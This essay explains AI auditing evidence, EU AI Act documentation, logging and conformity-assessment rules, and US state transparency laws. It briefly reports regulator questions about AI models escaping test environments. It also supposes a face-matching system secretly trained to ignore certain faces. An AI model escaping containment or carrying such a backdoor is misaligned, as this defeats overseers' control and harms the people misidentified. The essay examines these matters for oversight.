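# Documentation and Logs as Evidence in AI Audits

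## What auditors are given to read

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, and often of the organisation behind it, to find out whether claims about the system are true or whether it meets a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include in its subject matter an organisation's activities, its records, its technologies and its claims. Some auditors work inside the organisation. Others come from outside: consultancies, researchers, regulators and, in the European Union, notified bodies. These last are independent organisations that member states designate to check high-risk systems, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?*

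Much of any auditor's work is reading, mostly documents, logs and files that the organisation under audit hands over as evidence about its system.

Auditors could in principle examine the system itself rather than documents about it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and the developer's test results.

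Companies are reluctant to give auditors access to the model itself. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives some grounds for this reluctance, noting that even someone who can only query a model through an API can sometimes infer its characteristics, extract its training data, train a copy on its outputs or bypass its safeguards.

Another reason for starting with records is that many audit questions concern the past, and an auditor can query only the system that exists today. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months later. To investigate it, the bank needs to know which version of the model was in use that day, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who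 approved them, none of which it can learn by querying the current chatbot.

Auditors can be less certain of their conclusions when they rely on records, and Brundage and colleagues reflect this in a scale of four assurance levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. They could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

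### Six kinds of record

A model card is a short document in which a developer states a model's purpose, performance and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted developers to break results down by group, since an average can hide poor performance for one group. Their example card describes a smile detector whose "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also states that the age labels came from annotators, who looked at each photograph and marked the face as young or old.

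Datasheets do a similar job for datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It lists questions about why a dataset was created and about its composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for instance by age, and how. The paper includes an example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs, which lists 21.2% of the people as over 61. Three crowd workers estimated the ages for each image.

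A system card covers the whole product around a model, including its safety tests and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. The name now covers quite different documents. According to the paper, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes safety tests and outside evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.1 reports on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Meta's 22 cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see.

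The technical file is the documentation that Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require for a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool. A typical entry for a hiring tool might be a report on a test done before release, with the data, the measure and the results.

Machines write most of the other material auditors read, including logs, which are records of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) describe a system that extracts key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency. For each run, they wanted to log the version number, the time, whether the run finished, the system's confidence in each extracted fact, and any user corrections. An entry might show that version 12 read a permit at 10:42 and extracted the operator's name with a confidence of 0.71, and that a clerk then changed the name.

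A training-run record contains the data lists, code versions, settings, hardware logs and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) kept from training. Ojewale and colleagues want it to link each released checkpoint to a dataset version, settings complete enough to repeat the run, and the evaluation that justified release. For example, an entry might link one checkpoint to the dataset version "applications-v7", a particular code version and a test score.

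### Statements and traces

The six kinds fall roughly into statements that people write (cards, datasheets and most of a technical file) and traces that machines generate (logs and most training-run records). Waltersdorfer and colleagues make a similar distinction between static artefacts, which people rarely update, and dynamic ones, which are collected from a system during training or use.

Auditors can find purposes and reasons in statements. The smile-detector card warns against using the model to detect emotion, because the annotators labelled how faces looked, not what people felt. A log of the detector's outputs would not contain this warning or the reason for it. Statements are limited because someone writes them at one point in time, usually around a release, and chooses what to include. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as curated and static, often compiled by hand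 from internal notes and dashboards.

Traces are better than documents for establishing particulars, such as which input went to which version and in what order. They can also be more complete than any record a person would bother to write by hand. But they tend to contain little about who authorized what. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the tools developers use to track training runs preserve settings, data and code versions in fine detail but often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and why. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone weighed a risk before release will usually have to consult a document or interview someone.

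I̶t would be a mistake to treat traces as neutral.

An engineer decides which fields a log will have long before an auditor asks a question. In the permit project, the partners worked out their audit questions first and then chose traces that would help answer them. They concentrated on the system in use and captured only a few training parameters, so anyone who later asked how the model had learned would find little. Statements can also contain traces secondhand. For example, software computed the error rates in the smile-detector card before a person decided which ones to print.

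### What to ask of a record

Financial auditors have had longer than AI auditors to work out what makes a record good evidence. IAASA's *ISA 500* (2023), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, defines the quality of evidence by its relevance and reliability. The American equivalent, the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, is more specific about information from the company being audited. The auditor should test the information's accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over them, and judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

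Many records are evidence for a claim that is close to the one being audited but not the same. For example, a policy that obliges staff to test for age bias shows that the company requires the tests, but not that staff run them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) says that what it calls structural information reveals how a company intends its governance to work, but offers little direct evidence of how a model performs or what staff actually do.

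Documentation can cover the right subject but not in enough detail to answer an auditor's question. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are over 50. The datasheet lists 45.58% as aged 41 to 60 and 21.2% as older than 60, so the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 67%.

A record is accurate if what it says is true of the system. An auditor can find some errors just by reading the record. The same datasheet gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another; its counts of people with one photograph (4,069) and with several (1,680) add up to the first figure. Errors in the estimated ages are harder to find, because nothing in the datasheet would show if the crowd workers had guessed badly. Gebru and colleagues say they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues say a model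 card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators.

A record is complete if it contains everything it should. Completeness is easy to confuse with integrity, which means that the record hasn't been altered since it was made. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, report a case from a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount. A digital fingerprint of such a reading can be valid even if the reading covers only the beginning of the page. They therefore want every important record to include whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record's makers excluded and why.

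A record is authentic if it comes from the stated source, system and time. KPMG (2023) lists authenticity, credibility and susceptibility to bias among the attributes an auditor should consider. A record from an independent source needs the same care if the company has handled it. For such records in electronic form, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) describes testing whether the company modified them, or testing the controls over their handling. The same problem arises when an auditor receives an outside laboratory's evaluation as a file from the vendor.

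Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have tampered with it unnoticed. A system's own account of itself scores 0, and a log under the provider's control scores 1. Records that an outside witness has secured against later changes score 2, and records from a protected computing environment that provides evidence of their origin score 3.

That leaves traceability, the ability to follow a result back to the model version, data, code and decisions behind it. Mitchell and colleagues show why the version matters in their second example model card, for a classifier of toxic comments. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly, so a result without a version number could have come from either. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

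### Testing a claim about applicants over 50

A vendor that sells software for ranking job applicants might claim to have tested it on applicants over 50. Before opening any record, the auditor has to work out exactly what that claim means. "Tested" leaves open whether the tool did well. "Applicants" could mean real people or CVs that the vendor made up. "Over 50" could be based on dates of birth or on guesses from graduation years. The vendor may also have tested a different version from the one it sells.

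| Record | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | That the vendor reports a result for people over 50, for a named version | That the test took place, or that the ages are right |
| Datasheet for the test data | How many people over 50 the vendor counts in the data, and how it learned their ages | That anyone ran the tool on the data |
| System card | Whether the vendor describes a test of the whole product, including any filter that rejects CVs before the ranking model sees them | How the tool treated a particular applicant, or whether the summary omits bad results |
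| Technical file | The vendor's account of its test method, measures and results, and who approved them | That the tool on sale matches the tool in the file |
| Operating log | Which version ranked which real applications, and where it placed them | That a test preceded release; or anything about age, unless the log holds ages or the auditor can match it to them |
| Training-run record | Which checkpoint the vendor evaluated on which data, and whether the same applications were in the training data | That the ages are right, or that the vendor kept every run and not just the best one |

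Every entry in the middle column depends on the record being authentic and unaltered. Even when it is, no single row is enough to show whether the claim is true, and the auditor learns more by combining rows.

Suppose the datasheet lists 4,000 applications, 310 of them from people over 50 by date of birth, and the evaluation record names that dataset and version 3.2 of the tool. The auditor finds only 3,720 scores in the output, so 280 are missing. If the software skipped CVs above a certain length, and older applicants tend to have longer CVs, the test may have missed many of the older applicants it was supposed to cover. Whoever wrote the card could still report in good faith that the tool was tested on a dataset with 310 older applicants. The operating log might then show that customers are using version 3.4, in which case the auditor also needs a record of what changed.

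Agreement among the records makes them more credible, since a vendor would have to falsify several of them consistently. It is weaker evidence than it seems if they all draw on one source. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a body of evidence by its weakest essential record. Here that might be a spreadsheet of birth dates that a vendor employee typed in, and well-protected logs elsewhere would not raise the grade.

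If the missing scores are found, the birth dates are correct and version 3.2 is the one in use, the auditor can report that the vendor ran this version on 310 applications from people over 50. To judge whether the tool ranks older applicants fairly, the auditor would need the scores themselves and a standard to judge them by. It would be better still to run the tool on applications the vendor had never seen.

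## What the law requires to be documented and logged

The records that the vendor in the last example must keep depend on the law where it sells. The most detailed law is the EU AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's text with the July 2026 changes.

An auditor can learn from legal text which records should exist, who must keep them and for how long. A provider that cannot produce a required test report is in breach, however good its system is. But a legal duty to write a report does not show that the report is accurate, and a provider could comply by writing a useless one.

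Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were running late. If an auditor asks a hiring vendor for its technical file before December 2027, the vendor may not have written one.

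### The technical file

Under Article 11, the provider has to write the technical file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The file has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities and notified bodies what they need to check this. So it is partly a description and partly the provider's case for its own product. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, in nine items. (Small and mid-sized firms may use a simplified form.)

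| Annex IV item | What a hiring tool's file might contain |
|---|---|
| 1. General description: purpose, provider, version, hardware, interface, instructions for use | "Ranks CVs for office jobs; version 3.2; sold as a web service" |
| 2. Elements and development: methods, third-party components, design choices and the reasons for them, architecture, data and its origin, human oversight, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | The source of the 4,000 test applications, and a signed report of the test |
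| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control: capabilities and limits, accuracy overall and for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes | Error rates by age and sex, and a warning about CVs with unusual layouts |
| 4. Why the performance measures suit the system | The reason for counting how many suitable applicants reach the top 20 |
| 5. The risk management system | An entry on the risk that career breaks lower a score |
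| 6. Changes over the system's life | What changed between versions 3.2 and 3.4 |
| 7. Technical standards applied, or the solutions used instead | A list of standards |
| 8. The EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration |
| 9. The plan for monitoring the system after sale | A quarterly comparison of rejection rates |

Item 2 is the most useful to an auditor because it requires test logs, as well as test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The auditor can interview the people who signed, though their signatures don't prove that the results are correct.

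The annex is much less definite about what counts as a good test, and it sets no sample size or acceptable error rate. Item 3 requires accuracy figures for the groups on which the provider intends to use the system, but it doesn't name any groups, so a provider might report results by sex and native language and leave out age. An auditor could object that item 2 also requires the provider to explain how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, and that EU law forbids age discrimination in employment. I think the auditor's reading is better, but the provider's file would have all nine headings under either reading.

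Many hiring tools now contain another company's language model, which makes item 2 harder to complete. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for such a tool. In their scenario, the outside model reads the CVs, scores the applicants and helps produce the shortlist. The company selling the tool is responsible for its compliance but may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, so its file could lack a description of the component that ranks the applicants.

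Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. A company that turns someone else's ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an office assistant to rank job applicants, becomes the provider of that system. The original provider must then help the new one, and since July 2026 this duty has expressly included handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to make the system high-risk, so a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid it.

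Some Annex III tools will have no technical file because their providers have concluded that the tools pose no significant risk and so are not high-risk. These providers must still document that assessment before release, and authorities can ask to see it. Auditors should ask for it too, since it may be the only document the Act required.

### What a log has to contain

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to three purposes:

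- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

These purposes do not include explaining a particular decision to the person it affected, although a log that serves them will often help with that.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that, for most systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Two technical standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, cover that detail.

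Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a station against a watchlist. The log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these fields to check whether each match was right, but could not work out how often the system missed someone on the watchlist, because the minimum does not cover faces that produced no match. It also does not cover the software version or the similarity score required for a match. The general part of Article 12 arguably requires providers to record versions anyway, because they would find it hard to identify a substantial modification without them.

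*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a much broader reading of Article 12. It says the usual logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or whether anyone exercised oversight. For the hiring tool, this would mean recording whether the recruiter opened a rejected CV or just accepted the ranking. An auditor would certainly want to know that, but it is less clear whether the law requires it, as only the biometric rule mentions the people who check a result, and no authority can enforce Article 12 before December 2027.

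### Ten years for the file, six months for the log

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, quality-management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 19 sets a separate period for operating logs, which the provider must keep for as long as is appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, and each has to keep only the logs under its own control.

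Suppose a vendor releases a hiring tool on 10 January 2028, and on 1 March an employer uses it to reject a 56-year-old woman. In the autumn she learns that younger people with similar experience got interviews, and on 1 December she complains to the national authority. The technical file must be kept until January 2038, but the log of her application may lawfully have been deleted as early as the beginning of September.

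The authority can still read how the vendor tested the tool and how accurate it was for older applicants in that test. The file does not show which version ranked her, what score she got, or whether the software read her whole CV. The authority could rerun the CV through the tool if the vendor has kept the right version and the employer has kept the CV and the settings. The rerun would be good evidence of how the tool treats such a CV, but weaker evidence of what happened on 1 March.

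The gap also weakens the rights that the Act gives to people like her. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists a right to complain to a market surveillance authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems (Article 86). Neither right extends the log's retention period.

Six months is a minimum, and the applicant could argue that it was too short for hiring, where disputes often surface later. The employer might reply that data protection law discourages it from keeping personal data longer than necessary, and Article 19 expressly allows for that law. The employer may also have other evidence, such as a saved shortlist or a recruiter's emails. The logs of the vendor's own tests are kept for ten years because they belong to the technical file, so the authority could end up with a detailed record of how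 the tool handled 4,000 test applications but no record of how it handled hers.

Auditors also have to find out who controlled the log. If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controlled the log. If the employer installed the tool, the log may exist only on the employer's machines, and the vendor's instructions have to explain how to collect, store and interpret it. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires, so a bank may keep its records longer.

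The ten-year period can also end too early. It starts when the system goes on the market, so if a product is still in use in its eleventh year, an auditor might find last month's log but no file to interpret it with.

### Who can see the records

Article 21 requires providers to give competent authorities, on a reasoned request, the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, and access to logs under the provider's control. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential. An auditor working for a customer, a newspaper or a rejected applicant has no such right of access, and depends on a contract or the company's goodwill.

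In addition to the documentation, Article 74 gives authorities access to training and test data where they need it. They can also get access to source code, but only if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient, so most cases will probably be decided on the documentation.

The law gives providers a reason to be truthful. According to Eduverse's summary of the penalties, a company can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving misleading information, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties. But someone has to discover that a record is false before the company can be fined, and the authority will often be starting from that same record.

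### Systems with fewer duties

The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Those articles contain all the record duties described above except the deployer's. The Commission may limit a duty only where the product law gives equal or better protection and overall protection does not fall. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and duties concerned. Until then, an auditor of an AI medical device cannot be sure which rules will govern the device's file. Hiring tools are unaffected, because the power does not extend to Annex III uses.

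Machinery is now exempt from the Act's main requirements. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, including ones on technical documentation and logs. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

Older systems may matter more to auditors. According to the preamble of the EU regulation, a type and model lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without new obligations as long as its design does not change. The exemption depends on when the first unit was placed on the market. A vendor that first sold its hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without a technical file. A significant change to the design would end the exemption. An auditor would need a reliable history of the design to tell whether it still applied, but the vendor might have no duty to keep one.

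### General-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and agents. These rules already apply, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The provider must also give other information to companies that build the model into their products, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes its template for that summary as a common minimum. Providers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or give those companies information unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning it is among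 the most capable and could cause large-scale harm.

Annex XI requires the technical documentation to describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. It must also cover the model's development, including design choices and the reasons for them, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and the system's architecture.

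These rules have no counterpart to Article 12. A provider of a model with systemic risk must document and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require an automatic log that could be used to reconstruct them.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out two main documents for meeting these duties. The Model Documentation Form covers the information in Annex XI and marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies using the model. Signatories commit to keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model's release and to protecting the information from unintended alteration. The Model Report is for models with systemic risk. In it, the developer describes the model, its risk assessments and its safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. The developer normally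 sends the report to the AI Office by the time of release, without waiting for a request.

A Model Report is more useful to an auditor than a list of facts because it contains an argument that the auditor can test, though the argument is still the developer's. The AI Office can probe it in technical dialogues, meetings that the European Commission calls its first tool of choice for assessing compliance. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Office can also formally request the documentation that providers have drawn up and any additional information necessary to assess compliance.

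The Commission first used this power in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Sources differ on the date of the requests and the number of recipients. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mondaq counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission spoke of more than 30 companies across both subjects.

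By November the companies had replied, but the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If she is right, stricter reporting duties would only partly help, since a company cannot report what it did not record or notice.

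### California and New York

American states have focused on requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

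Developers in California may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. They must also send summaries of the risks from using models internally, and reports of critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require an independent audit, so outside readers with no access to the developer's files will usually be the first to check a published framework.

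New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports, though most of the information it reviews will still come from the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

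## How conformity assessors use the technical file

California and New York mostly leave outsiders to check what developers publish. The EU AI Act instead requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, with the technical file as the main evidence. For most high-risk systems, the company that wrote the file will carry out the assessment itself.

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who does the assessment. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) trace the article's assessment routes through the Act and the product laws it refers to. All four work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks whether assessment firms are competent, but they write in their own names.

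| System | Procedure | Who assesses the file |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
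| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's own procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and now machinery | None under the AI Act | Depends on the product law |

The hiring vendor from the earlier examples belongs in the top row. Its own staff examine its quality management system, the written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. They also judge whether the file shows that the tool meets the Act's requirements. If they overlook the 280 missing test scores, nobody else is required to look for them before the tool goes on sale.

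Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality system. Annex VI has no equivalent of the periodic audits in Annex VII, so an auditor who gets the file years later may be the first outsider to read it.

For biometric systems, the assessment route depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards for the AI Act were still unfinished when Jacobs and colleagues wrote. Without them, or EU common specifications in their place, a provider of a biometric system must go to a notified body. (Separate rules cover systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.) Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can choose to assess itself, so outsiders may read fewer biometric files as the standards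 improve.

The July 2026 amendments also made the AI Office responsible for any mandatory outside assessment of a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that is part of a very large online platform. The Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays them directly. The original proposal merely allowed the Office to use notified bodies. BSI (2026), a certification company whose Dutch arm is a notified body, objected to making this optional and asked how the Commission would decide which bodies to use. The amended article still doesn't specify how the Commission should choose.

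### A face-matching system under Annex VII

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that compares faces at stadium gates with photographs of banned supporters. No harmonised standard is ready, so the company needs a notified body to assess the system. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses both the company's quality system and the technical file.

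The company chooses the body and applies for both parts. It lists every AI system that the quality system covers, encloses the technical files, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The declaration makes it harder for a company to send one file to several bodies and keep the most lenient answer, but it can still pick a body with a lenient reputation. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess.

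The body then audits the quality system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision. It might read the procedure for collecting test photographs, the rules on who can approve a release, and the plan for monitoring false matches after sale. These documents are evidence about the company, not about how well this particular system matches faces.

Suppose the technical file reports two false matches in 20,000 test faces, a rate of 0.01%. The conformity assessment body can use the file alone to check the arithmetic and whether the test method sounds reasonable. Point 4.3 of the annex also entitles the body to full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for its task.

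The body finds that only 400 of the faces in the test data belong to women over 60, and that the system falsely matched none of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero false matches among 400 faces is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 0.75% (3 divided by 400). That would be 75 times the rate in the file, and would mean stopping seven or eight innocent women in every thousand. The file contains no false statement, but the test was too small to show that the file's error rate holds for older women.

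Under point 4.4, the body can require the company to supply further evidence or run further tests, for instance on 5,000 more photographs of older women. If the company's tests do not satisfy the body, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This duty depends heavily on the body's judgement, because the body decides whether it is satisfied and what is appropriate. Given the same file, one body might assemble its own set of photographs, while another might ask the company to add a paragraph about the limits of the test.

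Most such tests only involve running photographs through the system. Point 4.5 also gives the body access to the trained model, including its relevant parameters, but only if the access is necessary, the body makes a reasoned request, and all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. A body might need this access if it suspected that someone had trained the system to ignore a few particular faces, since no practical number of test photographs would be sure to reveal that.

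If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the body's conclusions and any conditions. If it fails, the body must explain why in detail. When the fault is in the training data, the company must retrain the system before applying again. Anyone relying on a certificate should ask for its annexes and the reasoned decision, because these are more likely than the front page to show whether the body ran its own tests.

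The company must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance or the system's intended purpose. The body then decides whether the changes need a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. It also carries out periodic audits. For these, it can enter the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and it may test certified systems again. The annex sets no interval for the audits and does not require testing during them. If the company retrained its model and wrongly treated this as a minor update, the body might not find out until the next audit.

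### Products with their own safety laws

A manufacturer of an AI medical device follows the assessment procedure in medical device law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Article 43(3), which legislators rewrote in 2026, determines what else the notified body can examine.

The original version, from 2024, applied the rule on retraining and points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 of Annex VII to these products, so bodies had the rights described above to data, further tests and the model. But it did not require an audit of the quality system, and some product laws don't either. For certain products, a body can examine one specimen and leave the manufacturer to check that the rest match it.

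Jacobs and colleagues argue that a one-time inspection is unsuitable for AI because it is inconclusive if a system keeps learning after sale or its behaviour is hard to predict. They say the assessor also has to look at how the company deals with changes and surprises. Their argument is strongest for systems that keep learning, but it also applies to models that never change. Such a model can perform worse when a hospital starts treating different patients, and someone at the company has to notice.

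The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments added an assessment of the quality system but removed the references to points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 and to the retraining rule. BSI warned that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test data sets for these products, and that bias and gaps in the data could go undetected. Jacobs and colleagues concluded more narrowly that testing or inspecting the AI system itself would stop being mandatory where the product law relied on quality assurance alone.

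The narrower reading seems more accurate, because deleting a power from the AI Act would not cancel whatever powers a body has under product law. BSI also sells assessments, so it has a reason to want them to be thorough. Still, bodies would have lost an explicit right to see the data, and BSI was correct that this mattered.

The deletion did not become law. The amended Article 43(3), in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 and the retraining rule in the fifth paragraph of point 4.6, so notified bodies still have access to data sets. It also adds points 3 and 5, on auditing the quality system and keeping it under surveillance, so the law now provides for assessing both the company and the system. BSI's paper and the article by Jacobs and colleagues describe only the proposal, although the article came out on 17 July, nine days after the date of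 the adopted regulation.

Two of the gaps that Jacobs and colleagues describe remain. AI in a product counts as high-risk under this route only if the product law requires an outside assessment, and medical device law waives that requirement for most custom-made devices, including some in its highest risk class. Their example is custom-made software that informs treatment decisions, where a mistake could kill a patient. Unless the software is high-risk for another reason, the AI Act does not require its maker to have a technical file.

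The other gap arises under product laws that let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. To skip it for high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system. When a manufacturer takes this option, no notified body uses its rights to examine the data and test the system.

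### A shorter form and a shortage of assessors

The Commission must design a simplified form for small and mid-sized firms. A firm that wants to simplify its technical file must use this form, and notified bodies must accept it.

It isn't obvious what accepting the form involves, but the better reading is that the body has to accept the format and can still question the contents. A small company might argue that the body can't ask for documentation beyond a completed form, but the form must cover the elements of Annex IV, and the amendments leave the body's power to demand further evidence intact. If the stadium company were a start-up, its form might have a single box for test results, and the body could still ask how many older women were in the test.

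Conformity assessment also requires enough certification bodies to read the files. In March 2026, the German testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported the company's claim to be the first organisation officially authorised to do this work.

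An accreditation body attests that a firm is competent, but the firm can carry out assessments under the Act only after a national authority designates it as a notified body. DEKRA's announcement of its accreditation does not mention designation. Public totals of designated bodies are hard to find, so the accreditation is better evidence that firms are preparing to carry out assessments than that any are ready.

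Each designation will cover particular kinds of system. A new Annex XIV lists codes for products and biometric uses, and for technologies such as image processing, generative AI and agents. An auditor who receives a certificate should check that the body's codes cover the system. The list has no code for hiring, since hiring vendors assess themselves.

Bodies that already assess medical devices and other Section A products can also assess the AI in them if their existing notification covered certain requirements, including independence and competent staff. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start to apply. BSI notes that authorities assessed staff like its own for their knowledge of medical devices before the AI Act existed. A specialist in infusion pumps would recognise a dangerous dose but might not notice that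 the same patients appear in both the training and test data.

### How much of the work is reading

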